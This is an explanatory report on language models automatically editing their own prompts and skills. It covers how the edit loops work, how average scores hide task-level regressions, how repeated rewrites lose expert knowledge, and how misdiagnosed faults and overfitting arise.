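# When language models edit their own prompts and skills: how the edits cause regressions, and why average scores miss them

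## How a language model edits its own prompts and skills

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Its output depends on that input and on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Changing the weights requires more training, which is expensive and, for many commercial models, not available to users. Changing the input only requires editing text, and developers increasingly have a language model make the edits. The system runs some tasks, then a model reads the record of what went wrong and rewrites the instructions for next time.

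A language model's edits to its own prompts and skills often raise the share of tasks that a system completes. They can also break tasks that it completed before, even when the overall share rises. How this happens depends on which text the model may rewrite and how the editing procedure chooses between the old and new versions.

### Prompts, skills and harnesses

A prompt is the standing text, sometimes a single line, that a model receives before the user's task. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) started from a question-answering system in which one prompt only instructed the model to write a search query from a question and a summary of the documents found so far. Automatic editing expanded this prompt to about a page. The new version instructed the model to search for what the first round had missed. For example, if the summary had the population of a small parish and the question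 was about the wider region, the model was to search for the region.

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as web search or a code interpreter. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the prompts, tools and skills, runs the actions the model requests, and returns the results as text. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are both harnesses.

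A skill is a stored document of instructions for doing one kind of task, sometimes with scripts. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* defines skills as folders of instructions, scripts and resources that agents can find and load when needed. Anthropic published the format as an open standard in December 2025. A sample folder in its *Building agents with Skills* contains a main file, SKILL.md, two other documents and a Python script that applies a template.

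Tank and Nama explain in *The Regression Tax* (2026) that a skill's short description stays in the prompt at every step, while its body enters only when the agent invokes the skill. An edit to the body can therefore affect only the tasks in which the agent invokes the skill, but an edit to the description changes the prompt on every task.

Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *SkillOpt*, write down what happens when an agent with a skill runs a task:

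(τ, r) = h(M, x, s)

Here M is the model with its weights fixed, h the harness, x the task and s the skill. The run produces a trajectory τ, the record of what the model wrote and did, and a score r between 0 and 1. Changing only s can change both the trajectory and the score. For instance, their procedure added a rule to a spreadsheet skill that the agent should write computed values into the cells instead of relying on Excel to recalculate formulas. The model could already do either, but the benchmark's grader reads cell values, so whether a correct calculation passes can depend on this rule.

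### The self-editing loop

People can write such rules by hand, and mostly have. Ding, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution*, a survey of the field, argue that manual refinement becomes impractical as the number of skills grows. The automatic systems differ in detail, but those that test their edits go round roughly the same cycle:

1. The agent runs a batch of tasks with the current prompt or skill.
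2. The harness records a trace of each run, including tool calls, error messages, the final answer and the score.
3. A language model, the proposer, reads the traces and writes a candidate edit.
4. The agent runs tasks with the candidate in place, and the system scores the results.
5. An acceptance gate, which is a rule fixed in advance, determines whether the candidate replaces the current version.
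6. The cycle starts again from the surviving version.

The proposer can be the same model as the agent or a stronger one. Yang and colleagues tested both options on two benchmarks. When small models edited their own skills, they improved 56 to 74% as much as when the larger GPT-5.5 edited the skills, so the gains don't come only from a stronger model's knowledge.

A careful experiment needs three separate groups of tasks. The proposer learns from the training tasks, the validation tasks help choose between versions during editing, and the held-out test tasks serve only to measure the final version. The test set is necessary because the final version was chosen partly for its validation score, so that score is no longer a neutral estimate of how good the version is. On HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that need several documents to answer, Agrawal and colleagues used 150 examples for training,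 300 for validation and 300 for testing.

Papers use different terms for their data splits. Yang and colleagues call the data behind their acceptance gate "held-out" because the proposer does not use it to write edits. This report calls it a validation set because the gate uses it to choose between versions. Yang and colleagues report final scores on a separate test split.

### GEPA: rewriting one prompt at a time

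GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, works on systems with one or more components, each with its own prompt. For example, one component might write search queries and another might summarise the results. GEPA keeps a pool of candidate systems and records each candidate's score on every validation example. At first, the pool contains only the original system.

In each round it picks a candidate from the pool and one component of that candidate, taking the components in rotation. It runs the candidate on three training tasks and collects the scores and written feedback, such as a compiler error or a list of the documents the search failed to find. In the next step, which Agrawal and colleagues call reflection, a language model receives the current prompt, the traces of the runs and the feedback, and writes a new prompt for that component. The model's instructions include the line "Identify all niche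 and domain specific factual information about the task", which helps explain how a one-line prompt grows to a page.

GEPA reruns the three tasks with the new prompt and drops the candidate if their average score does not improve. Otherwise, it adds the candidate to the pool and scores it on the whole validation set. This validation uses most of the system's computing budget.

To choose which candidate to edit next, GEPA finds the candidates with the top score on each validation example. A candidate stays eligible if it has the top score on at least one example, unless another candidate does at least as well on every example and better on some. Candidates that lead on more examples are more likely to be selected. When Agrawal and colleagues instead always edited the candidate with the best average, the search tended to stall, using its budget to refine a single early success. On four benchmarks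 with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, GEPA's method improved the average by 12.44 points over the unedited prompts, compared with 6.05 points for always editing the candidate with the best average.

So a candidate with a mediocre average can survive for a long time because it handles one example unusually well. But when the search ends, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average on the validation set.

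### SkillOpt: small edits and a strict gate

SkillOpt edits a single skill document and, by default, makes only a few changes at each step. The agent first runs 40 training tasks. The proposer then reviews failures and successes separately, in groups of eight, using the failures to find rules to add or correct and the successes to identify behaviour to preserve. It proposes adding, deleting or replacing pieces of text, then merges and ranks the proposals. SkillOpt applies at most four of them, a limit that falls to two as the run goes on.

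Yang and colleagues introduced the limit because an unrestricted rewrite can erase useful rules or fit the skill to a single failure. Removing the limit lowered scores by 1.8 to 4 points on all three benchmarks they tried.

The agent next runs the validation tasks with the edited skill. SkillOpt accepts the edit only if the average score is strictly higher than the current one. Even so, *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) reports simulations in which a single validation win lets through 24 to 41% of candidates that are no different from the current skill. SkillOpt stores rejected edits in a buffer, along with the drop in score each caused. The proposer sees this buffer for the rest of the epoch (one pass through the training data), so it can avoid repeating those edits.

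At the end of each epoch, SkillOpt runs 20 training tasks under both the previous epoch's skill and the current one. It sorts the results into improvements, regressions, persistent failures and stable successes. The proposer uses these to write longer-term guidance in a protected part of the document, and this guidance has to pass the same gate. Its benefit seems to vary a lot. In one comparison, leaving it out lowered the score on SpreadsheetBench, a set of spreadsheet-editing tasks, by about 21 points and slightly raised the scores on the two other benchmarks.

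In the runs with GPT-5.5 as both agent and proposer, SkillOpt accepted only one to four edits per benchmark, and the longest finished skill had 1,995 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

### Editing without a test

Some agents skip the fourth step. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* documentation describes an open-source agent framework that saves reusable procedures as skills and loads them in later sessions. By default the agent "writes skills freely", according to Nous Research's *Skills System*, including during a background review that runs after a turn of conversation. It typically does so after completing a multi-step workflow worth repeating, finding a way around an error, or receiving a correction from the user. The agent can create, patch, rewrite or delete skills.

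An automatic checker flags problems of form, such as a body that is too long, but it never blocks a write. Users can turn on an approval gate, which holds every change until a person accepts it. The reviewer can see the full diff. The documentation describes no step in which the agent reruns earlier tasks to check whether the new text does better or worse.

Part of the reason is probably that the jobs people give a personal assistant rarely come with a correct answer to check against, and many come only once. But without a comparison, a user will discover a broken procedure only when the task comes up again. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the same pattern in development teams without evaluations, which catch problems only in live use, "where fixing one failure creates others".

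Tools that write new skills also differ in whether they test a skill's effect on the agent. In Tank and Nama's comparison, the skill creator based on Anthropic's guide runs the agent with and without the draft skill, then uses the measured difference to rewrite the draft. The one based on OpenAI's guide only checks that the files have the right structure.

### How much the loop improves results

With a test in place, the loop often works well. Agrawal and colleagues found that GEPA raised the average score on the test sets of six benchmarks from 45.23 to 54.85 with Qwen3 8B, and from 53.03 to 65.22 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini. They also trained Qwen3 8B's weights by reinforcement learning, which took 24,000 runs per benchmark and reached an average of 48.91. The GEPA runs with GPT-4.1 Mini cost $86 in total.

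In *EvoSkill*, Alzubi, Provenzano and colleagues (2026) found gains for skills as well. One agent diagnoses failures and proposes a skill, and another writes the skill folder. The system keeps a small group of versions, and once the group is full, a new version must score higher than the weakest one on the validation set to be added. With Claude Code running Anthropic's Opus 4.5, accuracy on OfficeQA, a set of questions about US Treasury bulletins, rose from 60.6% to 65.8% in the best single run and to 67.9% when they combined skills from separate runs. On SealQA, where web searches return conflicting or unhelpful results, accuracy rose from 26.6% to 38.7%. The size of these gains is uncertain because they ran each configuration only once and the OfficeQA validation set had only 17 questions.

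An average score can also rise while the score on one benchmark falls. GEPA has a variant that sometimes merges the prompts of two successful candidates. With Qwen3 8B, this variant raised the average across six benchmarks from 45.23 to 52.40, but the score on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions about its output, fell from 36.90 to 28.23.

### Gains, regressions and the average

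The same thing can happen inside a single benchmark, task by task. To see it, one has to run the old and new versions on the same tasks and pair up the results. Tank and Nama do this for agents with and without skills, and their categories apply equally to a skill before and after an edit. If each run either passes or fails, every task has one of four outcomes:

- a gain, if it failed before the edit and passes after it;
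- a regression, if it passed before and fails after;
- a residual failure, if it failed both times;
- a retained success, if it passed both times.

The old version's passes are the retained successes plus the regressions. The new version's passes are the retained successes plus the gains. Subtracting one from the other removes the retained successes, which leaves an exact identity:

change in pass rate = (gains − regressions) / number of tasks

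Suppose that an edit takes an agent from 60 passes to 66 on a benchmark of 100 tasks. Either of these edits would do it:

| | Gains | Regressions | Passed both times | Failed both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit A | 6 | 0 | 60 | 34 |
| Edit B | 26 | 20 | 40 | 14 |

Edit A breaks none of the tasks that worked before, while edit B breaks a third of them. A rise in the total from 60 to 66 is consistent with anywhere from 0 to 34 regressions, because the new version could pass up to all 40 of the tasks the old one failed. Tank and Nama counted 553 gains and 324 regressions across eighteen comparisons, which is closer to B than to A.

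Some of these changes will be due to chance, since a model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next without any edit. Running both versions repeatedly can separate chance changes from those the edit caused, which the average score can't do. SkillOpt's gate would accept both A and B, even though SkillOpt sorts tasks into these same four groups when it writes its guidance at the end of an epoch. GEPA stores per-example scores that would distinguish A from B, but its final choice would still depend on their average scores, which are tied.

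## Rewrites that delete useful knowledge

When a language model edits a document, rewriting the whole text is riskier than changing a few lines, because anything the model leaves out is gone. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) reports an extreme case on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates everyday applications such as email and a file system. The agent used Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method in which a model keeps notes on what has worked and rewrites them as new tasks come in. After 60 steps, the notes had 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without any notes.

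Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse. They describe a single episode, so it's unclear how often such sudden losses happen. An acceptance gate with a reasonable number of tasks would probably reject a rewrite that lowered the score by almost ten points. A slower loss, in which each rewrite drops a few details, is harder to notice.

### The drift towards generic text

Zhang and colleagues also describe brevity bias, a tendency for repeated optimisation to end in short, generic prompts. In their example, from earlier work on prompts for writing software tests, the optimiser kept producing near-identical instructions such as "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected". This instruction adds very little, because a model asked to write unit tests would try to do this anyway.

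*AnalogAgent* (Bao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a second example, from circuit design. A model wrote code for a comparator, a circuit whose output switches when one voltage passes another. A simulator ran the code, and the results went into the prompt for the next attempt. At the first iteration, the prompt had about 4,100 tokens, including the simulator's warning about a particular node and a record of the methods the simulator had tried without success. By the tenth iteration, the prompt had 2,400 tokens, and general rules about transistor voltages had replaced much of this evidence. By the thirtieth, it had 1,400 tokens, and the only record of a failure was a Python error with no information about the circuit.

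This is one task, and Bao and colleagues did not measure how much the missing detail hurt. Some of the change may also have come from later attempts failing for different reasons.

The length of a rewritten prompt matters less than whether the rewrite dropped something the model could not have supplied itself. Some rewrites make a prompt longer. GEPA's one-line prompt grew to a page, although the original contained almost nothing that could be lost. Shorter prompts can also help, and Zhang and colleagues note that concise instructions often work better on HotpotQA.

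### Thirty rewrites without feedback

*How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Xiaomi and Alibaba. Each model received an expert-written skill, a one-sentence description of the skill's topic, and an instruction to identify problems and improve the skill. It saw no tasks, results or verdicts. Over thirty rounds, each rewrite replaced the previous version. Each model then used the skills it had rewritten, so the test could capture any benefit from adapting a skill to a particular model.

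The main test was *SkillsBench* by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), a benchmark of 87 tasks in fields from natural science to office work. The agent works through many steps and opens the skill when it judges the skill relevant. Guo and colleagues supplied one expert skill per task and left any accompanying scripts unchanged. They also used LogicBench, with 760 reasoning questions, and MedCalc-Bench, with 1,100 questions that require a medical calculation from a patient's notes. The prompt contains the whole skill in these two benchmarks, and the model answers once.

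With the original skills, the six models passed 40.2% of the SkillsBench tasks on average. The average pass rate was 7.1 points lower after one rewrite, 10.9 points lower after five and 14.6 points lower after thirty. After thirty rewrites, all six models scored below their original pass rates, by 10.3 to 23.0 points. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro gained 2.3 points (two of 87 tasks) after its first rewrite but was 11.5 points below its original pass rate after the thirtieth.

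Guo and colleagues also ran the other two benchmarks without a skill. Thirty rewrites lowered average accuracy on LogicBench from 86.2% to 71.4%, about the same as with no skill. On MedCalc-Bench, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 78.7%, below the 81.1% that the models scored with no skill.

The main SkillsBench figures come from one run per task, so chance affects them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna lost 23 points in that run, but when Guo and colleagues repeated its evaluation sixteen times with each version of the skills, the average loss was 13.2 points. Using that figure would bring the six-model average down to about 13. The rewritten skills still did worse in all sixteen evaluations, so the direction of the effect is secure. GPT-5.6-Luna passed 14 tasks at least once with the original skills but never in sixteen attempts with the rewritten ones. The reverse happened on only two tasks.

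Rewriting also made prompts less effective. τ²-bench gives a customer-service agent a written policy for an airline or a shop. After thirty rewrites of the policies, GPT-5.6-Luna's pass rate fell from 64.0% to 25.6% and GPT-6.1-Sol's from 72.6% to 18.9%. The losses are probably so large because a model can't work out a company's own rules from general knowledge.

In all of these results, the models edited without feedback. They never saw a failed task, and no check could reject a bad version. Hermes Agent's untested edits usually respond to something in a conversation, so they draw on new information that these rewrites lacked. The loss rates may therefore not apply to those edits.

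### What the rewrites removed

Without feedback, a model rewrites mainly from the existing text and from its own default ideas about the topic. To sample those defaults, Guo and colleagues had each model write ten skills without seeing the expert's text, given only the one-sentence topic and the same length target as in the rewriting.

They then split every original skill into items, such as list entries, paragraphs and code blocks. SkillsBench had 6,605 items. Another model judged whether each of the ten self-written skills contained the same content as each item, and whether the rewritten skills kept the item's full meaning. Shared words alone did not count as a match.

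An item is expert-only if none of the ten self-written skills contained it, and common if all ten did. Averaged over all six models and three benchmarks, 23.1% of expert-only items survived thirty rounds, compared with 84.2% of common ones.

Part of the reason is that a model can drop a common item and later write it again, but it is unlikely to do the same for an expert-only item unaided. An expert-only item therefore usually survives only if the model copies it in every rewrite. Among SkillsBench items that disappeared in the first rewrite, 6% of the expert-only ones were back by round thirty, compared with 30% of the rest. The first rewrite caused the biggest loss, removing about half of the expert-only items on SkillsBench. Even if a model kept 95% of them at each rewrite, only about a fifth would remain after thirty (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21).

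It is less clear why a model drops these items. An instruction to find problems may lead it to treat an unusual detail as clutter or a mistake.

A sample of ten skills could have missed things that a model writes only occasionally, so Guo and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna write thirty more per topic. On average, an expert-only item appeared in 1.1% of the new skills and a common item in 95.1%, so the original ten had separated the two groups well. The result also doesn't depend much on the judge. On a subset of 20 tasks, expert-only items were 49.5 percentage points more likely to disappear than the others with the original judge, and 52.5 and 40.7 points more likely with two other models as judges.

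Having a different model do the rewriting probably wouldn't solve the problem, because the models mostly lack the same knowledge. On average, 82% of the items that were expert-only for one model were also expert-only for another, compared with 48% expected by chance. In a separate test, GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-6.1-Sol each ran SkillsBench with their own round-thirty skills and with the other model's. All four combinations scored below the original.

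### Putting the lost content back

The pass rate fell as the expert-only items disappeared, but that alone doesn't show that losing them caused the drop. The models might also have added mistakes or made the skills harder to follow. To separate these explanations, Guo and colleagues restored lost content to the round-thirty skills.

They first removed any sentence that contained a weakened or altered version of a lost item, so that the restored text would not contradict it. They then made three versions of each skill from this base, restoring the expert-only items in one, the other lost items in another, and all the lost items in the third.

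| Average pass rate or accuracy (%) | SkillsBench | LogicBench | MedCalc-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original expert skill | 40.2 | 86.2 | 89.7 |
| After thirty rewrites | 25.7 | 71.4 | 78.7 |
| Other lost items restored | 30.1 | 75.0 | 80.0 |
| Expert-only items restored | 34.5 | 80.4 | 83.1 |
| All lost items restored | 35.8 | 80.6 | 84.4 |

On SkillsBench, restoring the expert-only items recovered 8.8 points, and restoring the other lost items recovered 4.4. Restoring everything put back the most text but recovered 10.2 points, only 1.4 more than the expert-only items alone, so the amount of text doesn't explain the recovery. The gap between expert-only and other items was larger for the customer-service policies. GPT-6.1-Sol's pass rate rose from 18.9% to 37.8% with the expert-only items restored, but only to 19.5% with the others.

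Guo and colleagues also tried the reverse, deleting a little under a quarter of the text of the original SkillsBench skills. They removed either expert-only items or the same number of words from other items. Deleting expert-only items lowered the pass rate by 4.6 points on average, while deleting other items raised it by 0.6 points. The experiment used two models and one run per task, and for GPT-6.1-Sol the two deletions differed by just 2.3 points, or two tasks. This is weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with the restoration results.

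Together they are good evidence that losing expert-only content caused much of the decline. But the SkillsBench pass rate stayed 4.4 points below the original even after every lost item was restored, so the loss did not cause all of it. The rest could be due to text the models had added, the new order of the document, or chance.

### Why text similarity is a poor alarm

A developer might try to detect this damage by measuring how far a skill has drifted. Guo and colleagues measured the distance between each version and ten skills the model had written itself, comparing the words in each pair of documents and giving more weight to distinctive ones. They scaled the results so that 1 is the average distance between two of the self-written skills. Across all models and benchmarks, the distance was 1.37 for the original skills, fell to 1.19 by round five, and was 1.22 at round thirty.

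This measure levelled off after five rounds, yet the SkillsBench pass rate fell another 3.7 points between rounds five and thirty. A measure based on meaning rather than exact words also levelled off. Losing one command or exception hardly changes a document's overall wording, but it can be enough to fail a task. In the customer-service test, GPT-6.1-Sol kept 66% of the expert-only items in the policies and still lost more than 50 points.

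Length is also an unreliable sign of lost knowledge. A check for sudden shrinkage would have caught the AppWorld collapse, but it might miss a rewrite that replaces specific advice with generic advice of the same length. The skills that GPT-5.6-Luna wrote for SkillsBench from the topic alone averaged 1,031 words, slightly more than the experts' 965.

Comparing each version only with the one before it can hide the later damage, even in the pass rate. A fall of 3.7 points over 25 rewrites averages about 0.15 points per rewrite. For GPT-5.6-Luna, repeated evaluations of the same skills on all 87 tasks had a standard deviation of about 4 points. A single comparison between neighbouring versions can't detect a change that small, but comparing the latest version with the expert's original can reveal the total fall.

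### Expert-written and model-written skills

If expert skills are valuable mainly for what models don't know, skills that models write for themselves should help much less. SkillsBench supports this, with some complications. Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and harness, and expert-written skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 improved. For three of the combinations, they also had the agent write its own skills before a fresh session attempted the task:

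| Pass rate (%) | No skill | Model-written skill | Expert-written skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

These figures replace an earlier, milder result. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on agent skills, reports that on an older version of the benchmark, agents with model-written skills scored on average only 1.3 points lower than agents with no skill.

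The deficit reflects more than gaps in the models' knowledge. Li and colleagues read a sample of the runs and found that the agent never opened the skill in 10 of the 12 they checked from Codex and Gemini CLI. In one Claude Code task, the agent used up the run writing the skill before it had delivered an answer. Other skills did contain confident errors. One stated that a 3D scan was in millimetres and applied a conversion that made the calculated mass wrong by a factor of a thousand. Counting this as an error is not entirely fair, because the benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well.

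*Evolve Where It Matters* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect when the skills were written differently. GPT-5.5 solved 35 of the 87 SkillsBench tasks with skills it had written before seeing any results, and 39 without them. Across three benchmarks with 207 tasks in total, 90 were solved with the skills and 88 without. So model-written skills are probably closer to useless than to harmful, provided that the agent opens them and still has enough time to do the task. That fits the LogicBench result, where thirty rewrites brought accuracy back to the no-skill level.

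In the ten SkillsBench tasks that gained most, useful skills from experts included the right data source and its quirks, the exact file format that the test checks, or a working script with sensible defaults. A model polishing the prose could easily mistake such details for clutter.

But expert text can also be unsuited to a task. On 13 of the 87 tasks, the average pass rate was lower with the expert skill than without it. In some cases the skill prescribed a complicated procedure where a simpler one would have worked. A rule against ever deleting expert text would therefore preserve some bad advice.

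### Ways to keep the knowledge

The simplest remedy is to stop rewriting the whole document. Zhang and colleagues' system, ACE, stores its notes as separate entries, each with an identifier and counters for how often it helped or misled the agent. A model writes new entries, and ordinary code adds them to the existing ones and removes near-duplicates. Entries can still disappear, but not because a model left them out while rewriting the document.

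They tested ACE on AppWorld with and without these incremental updates. The agent completed 63.7% of the standard test tasks without notes, 67.3% with ACE but no incremental updates, and 76.2% with them. This is fairly direct evidence that the form of the update matters. SkillOpt limits each step to four edits for similar reasons. AnalogAgent also updates its memory incrementally, and removing the memory lowered its average success rate from 92.0% to 79.4%. But that compares having a memory with having none, so it is weak evidence about how best to update one.

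Incremental updates preserve bad entries as well as good ones. When ACE learned from a stream of financial labelling questions without seeing the correct answers, its accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3%. Its accuracy rose on a second financial benchmark under the same conditions, so learning without the correct answers doesn't always do harm. Long streams of tasks lead to further losses even when each update is small.

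Guo and colleagues propose keeping the expert's text and marking the parts that matter most. Their method, SkillDiff, uses the ten self-written skills to find the expert-only items, tags them in bold, and adds an instruction for the agent to copy them into its plan word for word. On SkillsBench, this raised the pass rate of all six models, by 4.8 points on average. The method takes about twenty model calls per skill and requires no test tasks.

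The gains ranged from 12.6 points for GPT-5.6-Luna to 1.1 points, or one task, for Qwen3.8-Flash. Scores vary enough between runs that the smaller gains could be chance. The comparison was also with the plain skill, so some of the benefit may come from the reminder to follow the skill closely rather than from the choice of items. SkillDiff can't correct anything, so if a tool changes and the expert's command stops working, it may tag the broken command as important. As a compromise, Guo and colleagues suggest letting a model rewrite everything except the expert-only items, but they have not tested this.

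Outcome feedback can add new information that a rewrite alone lacks. Tan and colleagues started from GPT-5.5's own skills, which solved 35 of the 87 SkillsBench tasks. For each failed task, their system revised the skill up to five times, rerunning the task after each revision and telling the proposer whether it had passed. The total rose to 59. Two other methods that used the same kind of feedback each reached 52, so the improvement doesn't depend on one technique.

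This is strong evidence that feedback helps a model repair a skill, but it provides little evidence about whether the repair preserves older knowledge. Each task had its own skill, and the system tested every revision on the task it was trying to fix. It stopped at the first pass and never revised a skill that had passed at the start, so the number of solved tasks could rise but not fall, and a lucky pass counted as a solution. When one skill serves many tasks, feedback from one failed task can justify an edit that removes a detail another task needs. The gate will catch this only if it runs that other task or a test written to protect the old behaviour.

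## Edits that fix the wrong cause or work only where they were tuned

Feedback shows a proposer that a task failed, but the proposer still has to work out why. If it gets the cause wrong, it can keep adding sensible-looking advice without fixing the fault. Even an edit that fixes the failures may stop helping when the tasks or the model change.

### An answer before the reasoning

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection in the Dark*, describe a clear case of a wrong diagnosis. They ran GEPA on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level maths word problems. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, solved the problems, and the slightly larger Qwen3-8B proposed the edits. The starting prompt, which they identify as GEPA's official one for this benchmark, required output in JSON (a standard format for structured data) with two fields in this order:

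`{"final_answer": ..., "solution_pad": ...}`

The second field was for the step-by-step solution. A language model writes its output from beginning to end, so Qwen3-4B had to write its answer before working through the problem. It solved 23.81% of the 1,319 test problems. When Liu and colleagues swapped the two fields and changed nothing else, it solved 85.59%.

GEPA never made this swap. It started from the faulty prompt, and the prompt it returned scored 13.50%. The log of ten rounds shows what the proposer added instead:

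| Round | Version edited | Main additions | Validation accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 26 |
| 2 | Start | Meaning of "round trip", order of discounts, checking sums | 36 |
| 4 | Round 2 | Time differences, fractions such as "1/10 less" | 38 |
| 7 | Start | Breaking problems down, converting units, cross-checking | 28 |
| 8 | Start | Averages, "five times more", an example output | 22 |
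| 9 | Start | Numbered steps, formulas for rates and ages | 28 |
| 10 | Round 8 | Currency, "half as many", more checking | 24 |

In the other four rounds, the candidate did no better than its parent on eight training problems, so GEPA dropped it. Every surviving version kept the answer first, and the example output from round 8 showed the wrong order.

A field-order problem can look like bad arithmetic in the trace, so the misdiagnosis is understandable. Liu and colleagues give the example of a problem about two bags of three apples, where the model answers 8 and then writes "2 x 3 = 8" to match. When they sorted GEPA's diagnoses into categories, they found none about field order, whether the proposer was Qwen3-8B or OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini.

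The validation score rose from 13 to 19 of 50 problems, so it didn't reveal the problem. This rise is odd, because a prompt with a true accuracy of 13.5% should solve about 7 of 50 and almost never 19. Liu and colleagues don't explain the gap. The scoring may have differed, or the log and the test score may come from different runs. With GPT-4o Mini as the proposer, GEPA ended at 23.43%, almost exactly where it started. So it's much clearer that GEPA failed to repair the prompt than that it made the prompt worse.

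### Naming the cause

Liu and colleagues propose VISTA, a method that separates diagnosis from rewriting. One model reads the failures and suggests three causes, usually from a fixed list of failure types. Another model writes a separate edit for each cause. The system tries all three edits on the same eight training problems and keeps the best. In the first round, the prompt with the edit for field order solved six more of the eight problems than the starting prompt, while the other two edits brought no improvement. The final prompt scored 87.57% on the test set.

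Most of the improvement came from the list of causes. Its first entry describes an output format that puts the final answer before the reasoning, which is the fault in this prompt. When the model had to think of causes without the list, VISTA reached only 22.97%. The experiment therefore shows that a small model can fix the fault once someone has named it, but not that VISTA can find faults nobody thought to list.

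Liu and colleagues also tried a one-line starting prompt whose output format had a field for the answer but none for the reasoning. VISTA raised accuracy from 20.67% to 85.67%, while GEPA reached only 21.68%. GEPA's versions of the prompt told the model to solve the problem step by step but still allowed only the answer in the output.

*GEPA-Curator* (2026) helps the proposer in a different way, by showing it an earlier successful run of the same task beside the failed one. The proposer can then base its edit on a difference between the runs rather than on a guess. This probably wouldn't have exposed the field order, though, because the successful runs also put the answer first.

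GEPA can recover from a bad starting prompt when the fault is easier to see. *ESPO* (2026) reports a test with deliberately weak starting prompts, including one that told the model to lean towards "negative" when classifying tweets. GEPA raised average accuracy across seven datasets from 31.12% to 70.91%. An instruction like the one for tweets leaves a visible pattern in the errors, and the proposer can find the words in the prompt that cause it.

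### Faults that a stronger model hides

The GSM8K results come from small models and one random seed. Liu and colleagues also turned off Qwen3-4B's thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering. With thinking on, the order of the fields would probably matter much less. Liu and colleagues did not try a frontier model as the proposer, and one might well have identified the problem.

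An edit's effect can depend heavily on the model. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA produced a prompt telling a DeepSeek reasoning model to output only the boxed answer. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, rose from 85.2% to 90.8%. The instruction did no harm because the model had already done its reasoning before it wrote the output. For a model that reasons only in its visible output, the same instruction could greatly reduce accuracy.

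So a fault in a prompt can go unnoticed as long as the current model performs well despite it. Liu and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 Mini on AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems, and it scored 38.67% with the answer field first and 40.00% with the fields swapped, a difference of two answers out of 150. GPT-4.1 Mini was probably reasoning before it filled in the answer field even when that field came first, because it could hardly have solved so many problems with no working.

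GEPA then tuned the GSM8K prompt on GPT-4.1 Mini. The resulting prompt scored 22.74% on Qwen3-4B, close to the unedited prompt's score on that model. The tuning left the old fault in place without adding a new one, and a developer who tested only on GPT-4.1 Mini might never have noticed. VISTA's prompt, also tuned on GPT-4.1 Mini, scored 86.05% on Qwen3-4B.

*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) provides a more controlled comparison, although it concerns the burden of a format rather than the order of its fields. Fan gave models 100 hard maths problems with either a short request to think step by step or a detailed JSON format that listed the final answer last. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3% with the short request and 88.7% with JSON. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 88.7% with the short request but only 52.5% with JSON.

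Much of Haiku's loss came from hitting the output limit, but GPT-4o Mini lost 28 points even with a limit high enough to rule that out. Haiku scored 82.0% when it reasoned freely first and then converted its solution to JSON, and 54.3% when it did both at once.

Sonnet and Haiku scored almost the same on the short request, so no one could have predicted from those scores which model the format would hurt. The problem can also go unnoticed on easy tasks such as GSM8K, where the JSON format changed no model's accuracy by more than four points.

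### Rules that fit the tuning tasks

An edit can also fit the tuning tasks too closely. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, study what they call prompt distributional overfitting. They compare a prompt's average loss on its training tasks, L_train(p), with its loss on tasks that differ in some way, L_shifted(p). If each answer is simply right or wrong, the loss is the error rate. The gap is

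Δ(p) = L_shifted(p) − L_train(p)

Prompt distributional overfitting occurs when optimisation lowers the training loss but widens the gap between it and the loss on shifted tasks. The gap can widen even when the prompt improves on both. For example, if the training error falls from 20% to 10% and the shifted error falls from 40% to 35%, the gap grows from 20 to 25 points. The prompt has regressed on the shifted tasks only if the shifted error rises.

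Fu and colleagues tuned prompts on logic puzzles with three objects and tested them on similar puzzles with five or seven. They used two methods, TextGrad and REVOLVE, in which a model writes feedback on the answers and then rewrites the prompt. Over twelve steps, TextGrad's prompts grew from 41 to 351 tokens on average. Accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.2% on one kind of three-object puzzle and from 84.5% to 89.8% on the other. On the seven-object puzzles, accuracy stayed around 43% for most of the run and ended at 39.8%, below the starting prompt's 42.0%.

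The loss on the harder puzzles is small, and it isn't inevitable, since REVOLVE's prompts ended at 43.9%. Some of the loss may come from a change of model, because Fu and colleagues tuned the prompts with Qwen2.5-7B but measured the seven-object accuracy on two other small models.

In their wider comparison, across four models and six shifted datasets, TextGrad's prompts did worse than a fixed "think step by step" prompt in 14 of 24 cases, better in seven and the same in three. The biggest loss was about 11 points and the biggest gain about 18. Tuning on one set of tasks can therefore help a lot on another, but a developer can't assume it will.

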